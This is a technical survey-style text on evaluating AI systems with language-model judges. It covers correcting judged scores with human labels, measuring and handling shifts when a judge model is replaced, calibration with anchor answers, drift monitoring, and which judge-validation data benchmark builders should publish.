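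Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels per system, with an absolute minimum of 15. A judge becomes worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, where each label is as informative as about one and a half labels without the judge, and isn't worth using below 0.2. For pass-or-fail verdicts, these thresholds correspond to kappas of roughly 0.6 and 0.43. Thirty labels are enough for the method to work properly, but the interval is still wide. Even the good judge above would leave a margin of about ±10 points for scores in the middle of the scale.

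### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that when a judge is no better than the system it scores, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. More precisely, if the judge's agreement with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true pass rate, ρ² can't exceed 0.5.

If a system gives 90 good answers out of 100 and a judge agrees with people on 90 of the 100, the value of the judge's verdicts depends on where its ten errors fall. If the judge catches all ten bad answers but also fails ten good ones, each human label is worth up to 1.8 labels used without the judge. If it catches five bad answers and fails five good ones, each label is worth up to about 1.25. If it passes everything, it still agrees with people on 90 answers, but its verdicts contain no information and don't reduce the number of human labels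 needed.

The proof assumes pass-or-fail scores, human labels on a random sample, and a method that is right on average. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, but only for prediction-powered inference. In their tests on real data from MMLU (an older multiple-choice exam) and MT-Bench, the saving stayed below a factor of two in almost every case, and on MMLU it was often much smaller. It clearly exceeded two only when strong judges scored Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

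The condition for this limit, that the judge is "no better than the system", holds less often than it might seem. It fails in the worked example, where the judge agrees with people on 91% of answers and the system has a true rate of 46%, so each label could be worth up to about 3.2. It also fails on hard research benchmarks, where the best systems solve a quarter of the questions and a judge with a reference answer can mark most attempts correctly. Dorner and colleagues make an exception for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If the judge makes half as many errors as the system, their limit rises from two to four. The original limit matters most for benchmarks that are nearly solved and for judges without a reference answer.

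Later work has tried to use fewer human labels by relaxing the other assumptions. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) chooses which answers people should label as the evaluation proceeds. The builder can check the interval after each label and stop once it is narrow enough, whereas stopping this way would make an ordinary interval misleading. In simulations with deliberately faulty judges, the method stayed valid and needed fewer labels than its competitors. It is valid because it randomly selects the answers people check, so the judge's quality affects only how many labels it needs.

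Human feedback is still necessary. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if the chance of asking people about a pair of systems shrinks towards zero, the estimate of which one they prefer no longer improves at the normal rate, even with a judge's verdicts on every answer. This is because people's preferences vary, and even a very accurate judge can't reproduce each person's choice.

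Another approach accepts a small bias in exchange for less noise. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the combination that best fits both the human labels and the judge's verdicts. They keep the error rates within a plausible range calculated from the labelled answers, so that a handful of unusual labels can't produce an absurd error rate.

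On a set of toxic comments and a set of potentially unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, about as much as 10% more labels would. Splitting the answers by the judge's confidence raised the maximum reduction to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, and the estimate is biased if the range excludes the judge's real error rates, so a builder with plenty of labels has little reason to use this method.

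### What a results table should state

A results table should give the raw and the corrected score side by side, because the raw score lets readers redo the correction with better error rates. The two systems from the worked example would appear like this:

| System | Answers | Judged rate | Corrected rate (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 50.0% | 46% (41–52%) | 95% (89–97%) | 88% (83–92%) | 300, shared |
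| B | 1,000 | 15.0% | 4% (0–10%) | 95% (89–97%) | 88% (83–92%) | 300, shared |

The word "shared" means that the scores depend on the error rates being equal across systems. Fiedler asks builders to justify that choice and to report J for each system and the difference in J with its interval. With PPI++, the table would instead give the number of labels for each system and ρ².

The caption should name the correction method and say which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. These sources are the choice of questions, the limited number of human labels, and variation between repeated runs of the judge, and an interval may cover only some of them. Arawjo also asks builders to state how they sampled the answers for labelling and to confirm that nobody tuned the judge on the labels used for the correction.

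A claim that one system beats another needs a separate interval for the gap between their scores. Suppose system C answers the same 1,000 questions as A, the judge passes 45% of C's answers, and its verdicts on the two systems differ on 20% of the questions. The intervals for A and C overlap heavily. But an error in the shared specificity shifts both scores by the same amount, so it cancels in the gap, which is 6.0 points with a margin of ±3.4. If the judge's specificity is actually five points lower on A than on C, about three of those six points come from that difference in specificity.

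When J is low or clearly differs between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction with the most attractive result. For the biology questions, that would mean publishing no ranking until people had marked more of the answers.

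## Replacing a judge without breaking comparisons

The error rates used to correct a score apply only to one version of one judge, so a builder who replaces the judge can't reuse them. Scores can differ widely even between consecutive versions of the same judge model.

### How far apart judges' scores are

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models from four companies score 2,377 student essays three times each, and fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting any scores. The essays included 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000.

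A judge's severity is how far its scores fall below human scores on average. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them, so Llama gave the same essays 219 more points on average than Claude did. But all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a builder who chose a judge by correlation would not have seen this gap.

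The automated judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as that of the trained human raters, two of whom had marked each of the 1,400 English essays in the study. The Portuguese human scores are a weaker reference because they come from essay-correction websites that give one score per essay and don't identify the rater. These scores aren't enough to measure exactly how harsh a judge is, but the 219-point gap between two judges doesn't depend on them.

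On other benchmarks, the score gaps between judges have been both large and small. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a judge from a different model family gave scores about 11.5 points higher than the official judge did, but ranked the agents in the same order. In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial exams, a second judge changed no model's overall score by more than 1.7 points, perhaps partly because the judge marks only some of the answers.

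### What a new version changes

Five pairs of Sunkavalli's judges were older and newer models from the same company:

| Version change | Average change in score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
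| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

All five shifts are too large to be chance. If a leaderboard had scored last year's systems with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6, two equally good systems would appear 133 points apart. The correlations barely moved. Kappa changed clearly in four of the five cases, including a fall from 0.36 to 0.25 between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay level too. A change in kappa can therefore indicate that the judge has changed, but not whether scores went up or down.

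Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. All the judges ran on one hosted service, so some of the shifts may come from the service's software rather than the models.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled this out by downloading the weights. They tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter, using research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, or roughly half a point on the scoring scale. In smaller tests of hosted models, DeepSeek's larger V4 model was more lenient than its smaller one, but GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, so a builder can't guess the direction of a shift from the release date.

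A newer judge isn't reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. It compared each model with the next larger or newer one on three sets of human preferences, for a total of 18 comparisons. Only two showed a clear improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3, with 1.7 billion parameters, to the next size up. None of the nine comparisons between MiniMax releases showed a significant difference.

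The MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. If two judges differ on 10% of verdicts, confirming a two-point gain takes about 2,000 answers, and only one of the three sets had that many. So some of the newer releases may have been slightly better, but a builder would have gained little by switching.

### Three ways a new judge can differ

Zhang and Yang sort the changes into three kinds. This invented example shows how each would affect five answers:

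| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Shifted scale | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Changed order | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Lost resolution | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If only the scale has shifted, the builder can calibrate the old scores, here by adding one point to each. If the order has changed, the new judge has to rescore the old answers, because two answers with the same old score may need different new ones. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, it can't distinguish better answers from worse ones, and the builder should withhold it. Average scores alone are misleading, because they are identical for the old judge and the one that changed the order, and they make the judge that scores nearly everything the same look like the one that only needs calibrating.

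Zhang and Yang found an example of each kind. The proposals had scores from human reviewers, who had also identified flaws in many of them. A positive shift means that the newer version was more lenient:

| Version change | Average shift (standard deviations) | Pairs of proposals tied under the new judge | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | 18% | 37% |
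| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | 86% | 59% |

They class the change in Qwen as mainly a shift of scale. Gemma's average hardly moved only because two large changes cancelled out. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It had evidently read them, because it wrote a specific explanation for each one. When asked only to list flaws, it also listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. The failure was in turning this assessment into a number. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning restored some of the spread. On 48 pieces of code, the same model used the scale normally, though it was much more lenient than version 3.1. A builder therefore has to test a new judge on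 the benchmark's own task and prompt.

Only part of the turnover in the last column comes from the new versions. When Mistral Small 3.1 scored the same proposals twice, 38% of its top 30% changed. After subtracting such noise, Zhang and Yang attribute about 12 percentage points of turnover to the version change for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Mistral's 59% is especially uncertain because so many proposals tie that the top 30% depends largely on how the program breaks ties. Zhang and Yang's second analysis implies about 34%.

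To classify a change, Zhang and Yang propose three questions, in this order:

1. Does one score account for more than half of the new judge's verdicts, or does the judge barely separate good answers from flawed ones? If so, withhold it.
2. Do the two judges' rankings agree less with each other than each judge's ranking agrees with its own second run? If so, rescore the old answers or keep the old judge.
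3. Do the judges disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions? If so, calibrate.

On Zhang and Yang's published figures, all four pairs with repeated runs fail the second question, including Qwen and the two GPT models, for which they recommend calibration. They set thresholds before testing the GPT models, but only for the first and third questions. A builder who has the old answers should therefore plan to rescore them and use calibration as a fallback.

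### What calibration repairs

To calibrate a judge against people, a builder has it score some answers that people have already scored, calculates the average difference and subtracts this from all the judge's scores. Sunkavalli tested this on the Portuguese essays, after the preregistered part of the study. The judges' typical error was 191 points without calibration. It fell to 167 points with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A straight-line adjustment, which can also stretch or compress the scale, reduced it to 154 with 100 essays. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 essays. A large error remains because a judge that is too harsh on average is still too generous to some essays.

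This remaining error matters most near a cutoff. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays were ones that people passed and the judge Nova Lite failed. After calibration on 100 essays, this share fell to 10%, but Nova Lite now passed another 16% that people had failed, so it still disagreed with people on about a quarter of the essays.

Calibration works much better for averages. In a simulated switch from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, calibrating each version on 100 essays reduced the false 133-point drop to almost nothing, with a margin of about ±13 points. A leaderboard that reports averages can therefore gain a lot from calibration, provided the judge's error is similar for every system.

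When a new judge ranks items in a different order from the old one, calibration can increase the error. Zhang and Yang used 40 proposals to fit a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones, then tested it on the rest. The average error fell slightly for Qwen, from 0.83 to 0.81 points, but rose for Gemma, from 1.01 to 1.20.

### Choosing the anchor answers

All these checks need an anchor set. It should contain clearly good answers, clearly flawed ones and ordinary ones from several systems, all with human labels. Zhang and Yang used 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 natural ones. About 24 anchors were enough to diagnose the healthy open-weight judges correctly, as long as the set kept this balance. Among random samples of eight anchors, 62% contained too few sound or flawed proposals for the check.

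How many anchors a builder needs depends on the smallest shift worth detecting. Sunkavalli compared the two versions' scores for the same 20 essays and could detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays. For graded scores, a useful estimate is

n ≈ 7.85 × (s / g)²

where g is the shift and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two judges' scores for the same answer. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift. If s is 50 points, a 20-point shift takes about 49 answers.

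Pass-or-fail verdicts carry less information, so they need more anchors. The earlier formula for comparing two judges also applies here, with g as the change in the pass rate.

A small anchor set can also give the wrong size for a shift that it correctly detects. On Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, and the two models disagreed on 12.5% of accept-or-reject decisions. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and they disagreed on 33% of decisions. Calibrating on the anchors reduced that disagreement to 19%.

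### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

When a benchmark tests the same hosted system every month, the system's score may fall because the system has become worse or because the judge has become stricter. Rescoring fixed anchor answers separates the two explanations, since a change in the system can't affect answers it has already given.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, built a monitor on this principle for companies that check their AI products continuously. In the main test, a judge scored a sample of 1,200 chatbot answers as they arrived. After every fifth answer, it also rescored one of 200 human-labeled anchors. Partway through, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 100 anchor verdicts. With 50 anchors and one anchor verdict per 20 answers, it detected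 only 7% of the changes.

The more lenient judge was an easy test in one respect, because the monitor checks the product only for falling scores and so could never attribute a rise to the product. Li therefore also gave the original judge a stricter prompt. The monitor correctly attributed the drop in scores to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other 10. When Li repeated the test with summaries, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect, the monitor was correct in all 120 runs.

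Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check has about a 64% chance of raising at least one in 20 independent checks. Li simulated the common practice of repeating an ordinary test after every new anchor verdict, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets. A running total starts at 1, and each anchor verdict multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 if the judge hasn't changed. The total grows if the judge's scores keep drifting in one direction. By a known theorem, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 if the judge hasn't changed. Li tracks ten totals, one for each direction on each of five rating scales, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often someone checks them. A benchmark builder who checks only a few times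 a year can use a simpler method, dividing the 5% by the number of planned checks.

The anchors only work while their human labels remain valid. If the builder rewrites the labelling rules, people need to label the anchors again, or a correct judge will appear to have drifted.

### The replacement procedure

A builder can replace a judge in seven steps:

1. At launch, store the anchor answers, their human labels and the verdicts from at least two runs of the current judge.
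2. Choose a candidate and run both judges on the anchors while the old one still works. With a hosted judge, this means starting as soon as its owner announces a retirement date.
3. Classify the change. Look first for a loss of resolution, then at the order of the answers, and last at the average. Also calculate the shift separately for each evaluated system.
4. If the candidate has lost resolution, reword its prompt and test again, or try another model.
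5. Compare the candidate with human labels on held-out answers, since agreement with the old judge may only mean that it makes the same mistakes.
6. Have the new judge rescore every stored answer on the leaderboard. If that is impossible, calibrate, and mark the converted scores as estimates.
7. Publish the result as a new version of the leaderboard, and leave the old one online.

The fifth step is easier with a written standard. *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models write operational plans, accepts a judge only if its kappa with the experts' majority label is at least as high as the experts' average kappa with one another, and its F1 score on failed items is at least 0.80. The current judge passed, with a kappa of 0.54 against 0.43 for the experts and an F1 of 0.82. The first condition is rather lenient because it compares the judge with a pooled label, but the same test can be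 applied to any replacement.

*M-GATE* has a written policy for the sixth and seventh steps. Its builders store all the evaluated systems' translations, so a new panel of judges can score them without rerunning the systems. Each panel gets its own version number, the old scores stay frozen, and no leaderboard version mixes scores from two panels. If a full rescore is too expensive, the policy allows them to rescore a sample and correct the offset between the panels. A single offset is reasonable for a change like Qwen's but would have failed for Gemma.

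Rescoring can introduce errors of its own. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) studied benchmarks graded by ordinary programs. On τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, a correct and announced fix to the grading program reversed 4 of 136 pairwise orderings and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In another part of the benchmark, the rescoring command misread the type of four stored files, lowering their scores by 59 to 82 points, and printed the new scores without stopping. A builder should therefore rescore a few answers first and inspect the largest changes by hand. Liu also recommends publishing a table of the scores before and after rescoring.

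Readers should be able to tell from the version number which scores they can compare. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Australian clinical policy, lists in a table what changed in each release and whether it affected scoring. Some releases only added models, so their scores remain comparable with earlier ones. Another release corrected a single answer key, and the builders rescored that question from the stored replies without running any model again.

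### When only the old verdicts survive

If the old judge is no longer available, the builder can have the new judge mark the same answers and compare its verdicts with the old judge's stored ones. Sunkavalli could compare Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 this way on the Portuguese essays, but not on the English ones.

People can also still measure the old judge's error rates. They label a sample of the old answers, and the builder compares the labels with the stored verdicts. With error rates for both judges, the builder can estimate what the old judge would have given a new system:

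expected old score = old false-positive rate + (old J / new J) × (new score − new false-positive rate)

In the earlier invented example of a replaced judge, the old judge has a J of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 20%, and the new one has a J of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 10%. If a system scores 40% under the new judge, its expected score under the old one is 0.20 + (0.70 / 0.75) × (0.40 − 0.10), or 48%.

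The gap between the judges depends on the system, so adding eight points to every new score would be simpler but inaccurate. The gap is ten points for a system with no good answers, eight for one with 40% good answers and five for one with only good answers. The formula allows for this, but it assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every system. Fiedler's biology questions showed that this assumption can be badly wrong.

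Correcting both scores to the human scale is usually clearer. Here both corrected scores are 40%, so the two systems are equally good. However, the correction widens the margin of error. If each corrected score has a margin of ±5.3 points, as in the earlier example with 300 labels, and the errors are independent, the difference has a margin of about ±7.5 points. The comparison then can't reliably detect small gaps between an old system and a new one.

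Without the old answers, neither comparison is possible. The builder can still rerun an old system, if one is available, and have the new judge mark its new answers. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) did something similar after correcting a benchmark of office tasks. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one, so eight points of any apparent progress since 2024 could come from changes to the benchmark. Rerunning one system gives only a rough estimate of how much scores shift, since the shift may differ for stronger models. If no old system can be rerun either, the old leaderboard is a historical record, and new systems need a separate leaderboard.

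### Keeping an ageing judge or adopting a better one

Comparability is a strong reason to keep an old judge only if the builder doesn't have the answers behind its published scores. A builder who has stored every answer can rescore them all with the new judge, which puts all the systems on the new scale. For most benchmarks, this costs far less than producing the answers did.

A new judge that changes the ranking may be better than the old one. Of Zhang and Yang's six open-weight judges, Gemma 4 agreed best with the human reviewers, but it also reordered the proposals substantially. Its rank correlation with the reviewers was 0.59, while the others were between 0.29 and 0.35. A benchmark builder who required a new judge to reproduce the old ranking would have rejected Gemma 4. The old ranking is a good target only if there is independent evidence that it was right.

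An old judge can also become less accurate without changing. As evaluated systems improve, their mistakes become harder to spot, and more of their correct answers are to questions the judge couldn't solve itself. Error rates measured on older, weaker systems then no longer apply. To detect this, a builder should collect new human labels on a sample of recent answers every year or so, even if the judge is pinned and its anchor scores haven't changed.

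Small improvements rarely justify a switch. In the invented example, the new judge raises J from 0.70 to 0.75. For systems with about 40% good answers, detecting a given gap then takes about one-sixth fewer answers. A builder could get the same benefit by adding questions, without making any published score obsolete. A competition already under way should also finish with the judge it started with.

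Switching judges is worthwhile when the new judge agrees with held-out human labels more than the old one does, by more than the margin of error, or when the old judge is about to become unavailable. The builder should then move the whole leaderboard to the new judge at once. If the old judge is open-weight, it can keep scoring new systems in a second column for a year, so that people who cite the old scores have time to move to the new ones. If it is proprietary, that column has to end when the owner retires the model.

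## Publishing the judge-validation data

To correct a benchmark's scores or relate an old judge's scores to a new one's, researchers need answers that both people and the judge have marked. The benchmark's builder already has these, but other researchers can get them only if the builder publishes the validation set with each person's labels and the judge's outputs.

### What one agreement figure leaves out

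Suppose a paper reports 90% agreement on a set with as many good answers as bad ones. The judge may be lenient, passing all the good answers and 20% of the bad ones, or strict, failing all the bad answers and 20% of the good ones. Its J is 0.80 in both cases. If the judge passes half of a new system's answers, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a true rate of 37.5% if it is lenient and 62.5% if it is strict. A reader who has only the agreement figure can't tell which estimate is right.

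Both error rates would answer that question, but other questions need a row of data for each response. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, compares two judges with the majority verdict of three people on 997 responses. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority on 90.8% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 91.5%, but only of the 973 responses for which it returned a usable verdict. If the 24 missing verdicts count as errors, Claude's figure falls to 89.3%, below GPT-5.5's. On the 973 responses that both judges marked, GPT-5.5's agreement could be anywhere from 90.5% to 93.0%, so these figures don't show which judge did better. With the individual verdicts, readers could calculate GPT-5.5's agreement on those 973 responses and compare the judges using McNemar's test. The JailbreakBench file of 300 items allows this test for its six judges.

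An overall figure can also hide a topic on which the judge fails. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) had a compressed version of Qwen3.5 35B compare a better and a worse answer to each of 485 questions, in both orders. With the stricter of two prompts, it chose the better answer in 80% of all comparisons, but in only 38% of the 154 comparisons about following precise instructions. A combined figure can hide differences between languages too. According to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), Dinh and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.948 between judges and expert graders on science exams, but they pooled English and German. A reader would need the individual grades to tell whether the judges were equally good in both languages.

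The published validation data needs to include human labels as well as the judge's verdicts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that answering any question about the judge itself requires either correct labels or several wordings of the judge's instructions. For example, to tell whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, a reader needs its rates of false passes and false fails on each criterion. A reliability coefficient calculated from the verdicts alone doesn't provide those rates, and its value depends partly on which answers are in the set.

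| What an outside reader wants to do | What the release must contain | Needs the texts? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate another measure, or count missing verdicts differently | Human label and verdict for each answer | No |
| Test whether two judges differ | Both judges' verdicts on the same labelled answers | No |
| Compare errors across systems or topics | Labels and verdicts, with the system and topic of each answer | No |
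| Correct a published score | Labels, verdicts and sampling weights | No |
| Find out why the judge erred | Question, answer, labelling rules and raw output | Yes |
| Try a new judge | Question, answer, reference or rubric, and human label | Yes |
| Connect an old judge to its successor | The same, with the old judge's verdicts and version | Yes |

### The fields of a release

The validation data is easiest to publish as three files (answers, human labels and judge outputs) linked by an identifier for each answer, because one answer can have three human labels and verdicts from six judges. The table below joins the three files for a single invented answer.

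| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Item | physics-0412: "A sample contains 8.0 g of an isotope with a half-life of 6 hours. How much is left after 24 hours?" |
| Reference answer | 0.5 g |
| Answer | "Four half-lives have passed, so one sixteenth is left, which is 500 mg." |
| Evaluated system | Name, version and settings of the system |
| Each person's label | R1: pass. R2: fail ("not in grams"). R3: pass |
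| Adjudicated label | Pass |
| Labelling rules | Version 1.2, in which rule 4 accepts equivalent units |
| Split | Held-out |
| Sampling weight | 10 |
| Judge version | Model name with file hash, or dated snapshot |
| Judge prompt | Version 3, with the full text in a separate file |
| Settings | Temperature 0, seed 7, at most 2,000 tokens of output |
| Date and run | October 14, 2026, run 1 of 2 |
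| Raw output | "The reference is 0.5, but the answer is 500. Verdict: FAIL" |
| Parsed verdict | Fail |

A table of error counts would show this answer only as one wrong fail. The raw output shows that the judge ignored the units, and a builder who finds several such cases can add a line about units to the prompt. R2's label shows that one person also overlooked rule 4, which readers couldn't see if the builder had published only the adjudicated label.

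It is easy to forget the sampling weight, which is the number of answers in the full benchmark that a labelled answer represents. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, each answer the judges disagree on has a weight of 1, and each labelled answer they agree on has a weight of about 10.9. A reader who didn't know the weights would seriously underestimate how often both judges agree with the human labels.

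The release needs both the raw output and the parsed verdict because the program that extracts verdicts can fail too. Usami and colleagues told their judges to reply with only a verdict in a fixed format. One judge, Devstral Small 2, added formatting marks around the verdict in 211 of 612 replies. The program rejected those replies, and the researchers didn't score the judge. This was a sensible rule to set in advance, but someone willing to strip the marks and use the judge would want to see the replies.

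Pairwise comparisons also need a field for the order in which each person and each judge saw the two answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) records this order for its annotators, so readers can check whether people favoured whichever text came first. The annotators look for statements that go beyond the evidence and must quote the words that do so. If two annotators disagree, readers can see which words each had in mind.

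### Judges and prompts that lost

The release should include the judges and prompts that the builder tried and rejected. Readers can then see how many candidates the builder compared, which affects how much of the winner's score on the development answers is due to luck. They can also check the choice against their own priorities. A builder may have rejected a judge for failing too many good answers, while another researcher may care more about whether it passes bad ones.

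The rejected judges' published verdicts are also useful when the official judge is retired, because they show how well each rejected judge would work as a replacement. This requires the runner-up's verdicts on the held-out answers too. The builder can safely collect those once the choice is final, because they can no longer influence it.

Publishing failed prompts takes almost no space and can save others from repeating them. The materials for *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of bias in judges that compare two answers, list every prompt the researchers tested, including the paraphrases.

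### What existing releases contain

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench's questions and expert votes, along with 30,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and the users' preferences. OpenAI has since shut down the original judge, but the expert votes are still useful. *Reliability without Validity* used them in 2026 to test Claude Opus 4.6, and Dorner and colleagues used MT-Bench data to test their limit on how many human labels a judge can save. Krumdick and colleagues were able to find the errors in GPT-4's reference answers because those were public too. Published labels from other datasets, including HealthBench, let Han and Kim test their panel of judges without recruiting anyone.

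Some recent releases document their judges much more fully. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) includes 87,618 human labels, the raw outputs of 170,890 judge calls, the exact prompts, and the programs that produce each table. In its largest experiment, 40 judges scored the same 2,430 items, so a reader can compare any two judges directly. The release also gives the exact model identifier and the date of the calls for every judge on a hosted service.

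*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* has a similar release, which also includes replies that the program couldn't read and a record of which calls the researchers had to repeat. Where the service returned a more exact version name than the one requested, the release includes both names. *Reliability without Validity* promises to release about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with their written reasoning. Readers could then calculate agreement and kappa on the same MT-Bench comparisons, since the paper's own figures for the two don't cover the same set.

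*Judge's Verdict* provides its labelled answers and the code for running judges on them. The listed materials don't include the verdicts of its 54 judges, so anyone who wants to compare those judges has to rerun them, if they are still available.

A release can also be small. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes an AI platform for analysing brain scans, checks its judges by hand on a random 20% of the results and publishes the graded sheet. The human verdict matched the judge's on 261 of 272 items. All 11 differences were in one benchmark, which tests whether evidence supports the platform's claims. On the other two, the judges matched the human on all 12 and all 15 items, but these samples are too small to be strong evidence. The 95% interval for 12 out of 12 goes down to 76%. The human checker also compared each item with the judge's recorded verdict,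 which may have influenced the checks. Because the sheet is public, someone else can grade the same items without looking at the verdicts.

Other researchers reuse judges' verdicts as well as human labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which studies how to combine many unreliable judges, started from the verdicts of 32 judges in the JudgeBench dataset and 44 sets of verdicts in another dataset, LLMBar. Neither collection was varied enough, because JudgeBench's judges all had accuracies between 54% and 84% and many of LLMBar's were the same model with different prompts. The researchers could fill the gap by running new judges because the questions and answers were public. A builder who has tried judges from several model families, including weak ones, should therefore publish all of their verdicts. Yang, Fröbe and colleagues go further with Auto-Judge, a dataset made for testing judges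 of systems that look up documents and cite them.

### How often builders publish the data

Nobody seems to have counted how many benchmark papers publish their validation data, but surveys have counted how many check the judge at all. Yang and colleagues surveyed text-generation papers and found 679 that used a language model as a judge. Of these, 254 compared the model's judgments with people's.

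Another 179 papers used both a judge and human evaluation but reported no comparison between them. In about 137 of these (76%), people and the judge assessed at least one of the same qualities. If both also scored the same answers, the authors had the data to measure agreement, and publishing the individual scores would have let readers measure it too.

Even published agreement figures can be hard to collect. Yang and colleagues used a language model to extract them from the papers, and it found an average of 4.3 figures per paper, while human readers found 13.9. It missed so many mainly because the software that converted the PDFs to text lost most of the tables. Publishing the figures in a plain data file would avoid this problem.

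In the multilingual survey, 23 of 33 papers compared the judge with human judgments or correct labels in at least one language, but not always in every language the judge covered. Mendonca and colleagues, for example, built a judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Readers can see such a gap immediately if the released data include the language of each answer.

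Audits of benchmark papers don't always check for validation data. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026) scored papers on how well they disclosed the identity of the benchmark, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost and the breakdown of failures. A paper could therefore get full marks without publishing any human labels for its judge. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four on older benchmarks averaged 0.66.

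### Cards and datasheets

Several researchers have proposed standard forms for describing a judge. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed, with 45 questions on five cards. The cards cover the context of the evaluation, the criteria, the trial phase, the final judge and the evaluation of its scores.

Many of the questions match the advice in earlier sections. Builders have to state whether the judge is proprietary and, if so, whether they offer an open-source alternative. They also have to list the models, prompts and settings they tried, and say whether they reported the results. Other questions cover whether the test set included hard cases, whether builders changed the criteria after seeing the judge's performance, and how they plan to maintain or retire an evaluation that stays in use.

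None of the 45 questions covers publishing the labelled answers. The closest one covers whether the paper presents unaggregated results, but a table broken down by topic would satisfy it. A builder could therefore answer every question honestly and still leave readers unable to check any of the verdicts. Chehbouni and colleagues also don't test whether filling in the cards leads to better evaluations. The checklist in the multilingual survey calls for validation and confidence estimates in each language and for the labellers' language skills, pay and conflicts of interest, but it doesn't call for their labels either.

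Usami and colleagues adapt the datasheet, a form that researchers already use to describe datasets, to judges, and want a test to support every entry. They define a judge as the combination of model, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, parsing program and serving software, so changing any of these creates a new judge that needs its own tests.

The published validation data include three main quantities for each judge. The first is the share of replies that the program can't use, which must not exceed 1%. The second is how often the judge prefers one of two identical answers instead of calling a tie. The third is how often it picks the better of two different answers. The builder also has to say how much each kind of error would matter in practice, since a tie may be harmless in one use but useless in another.

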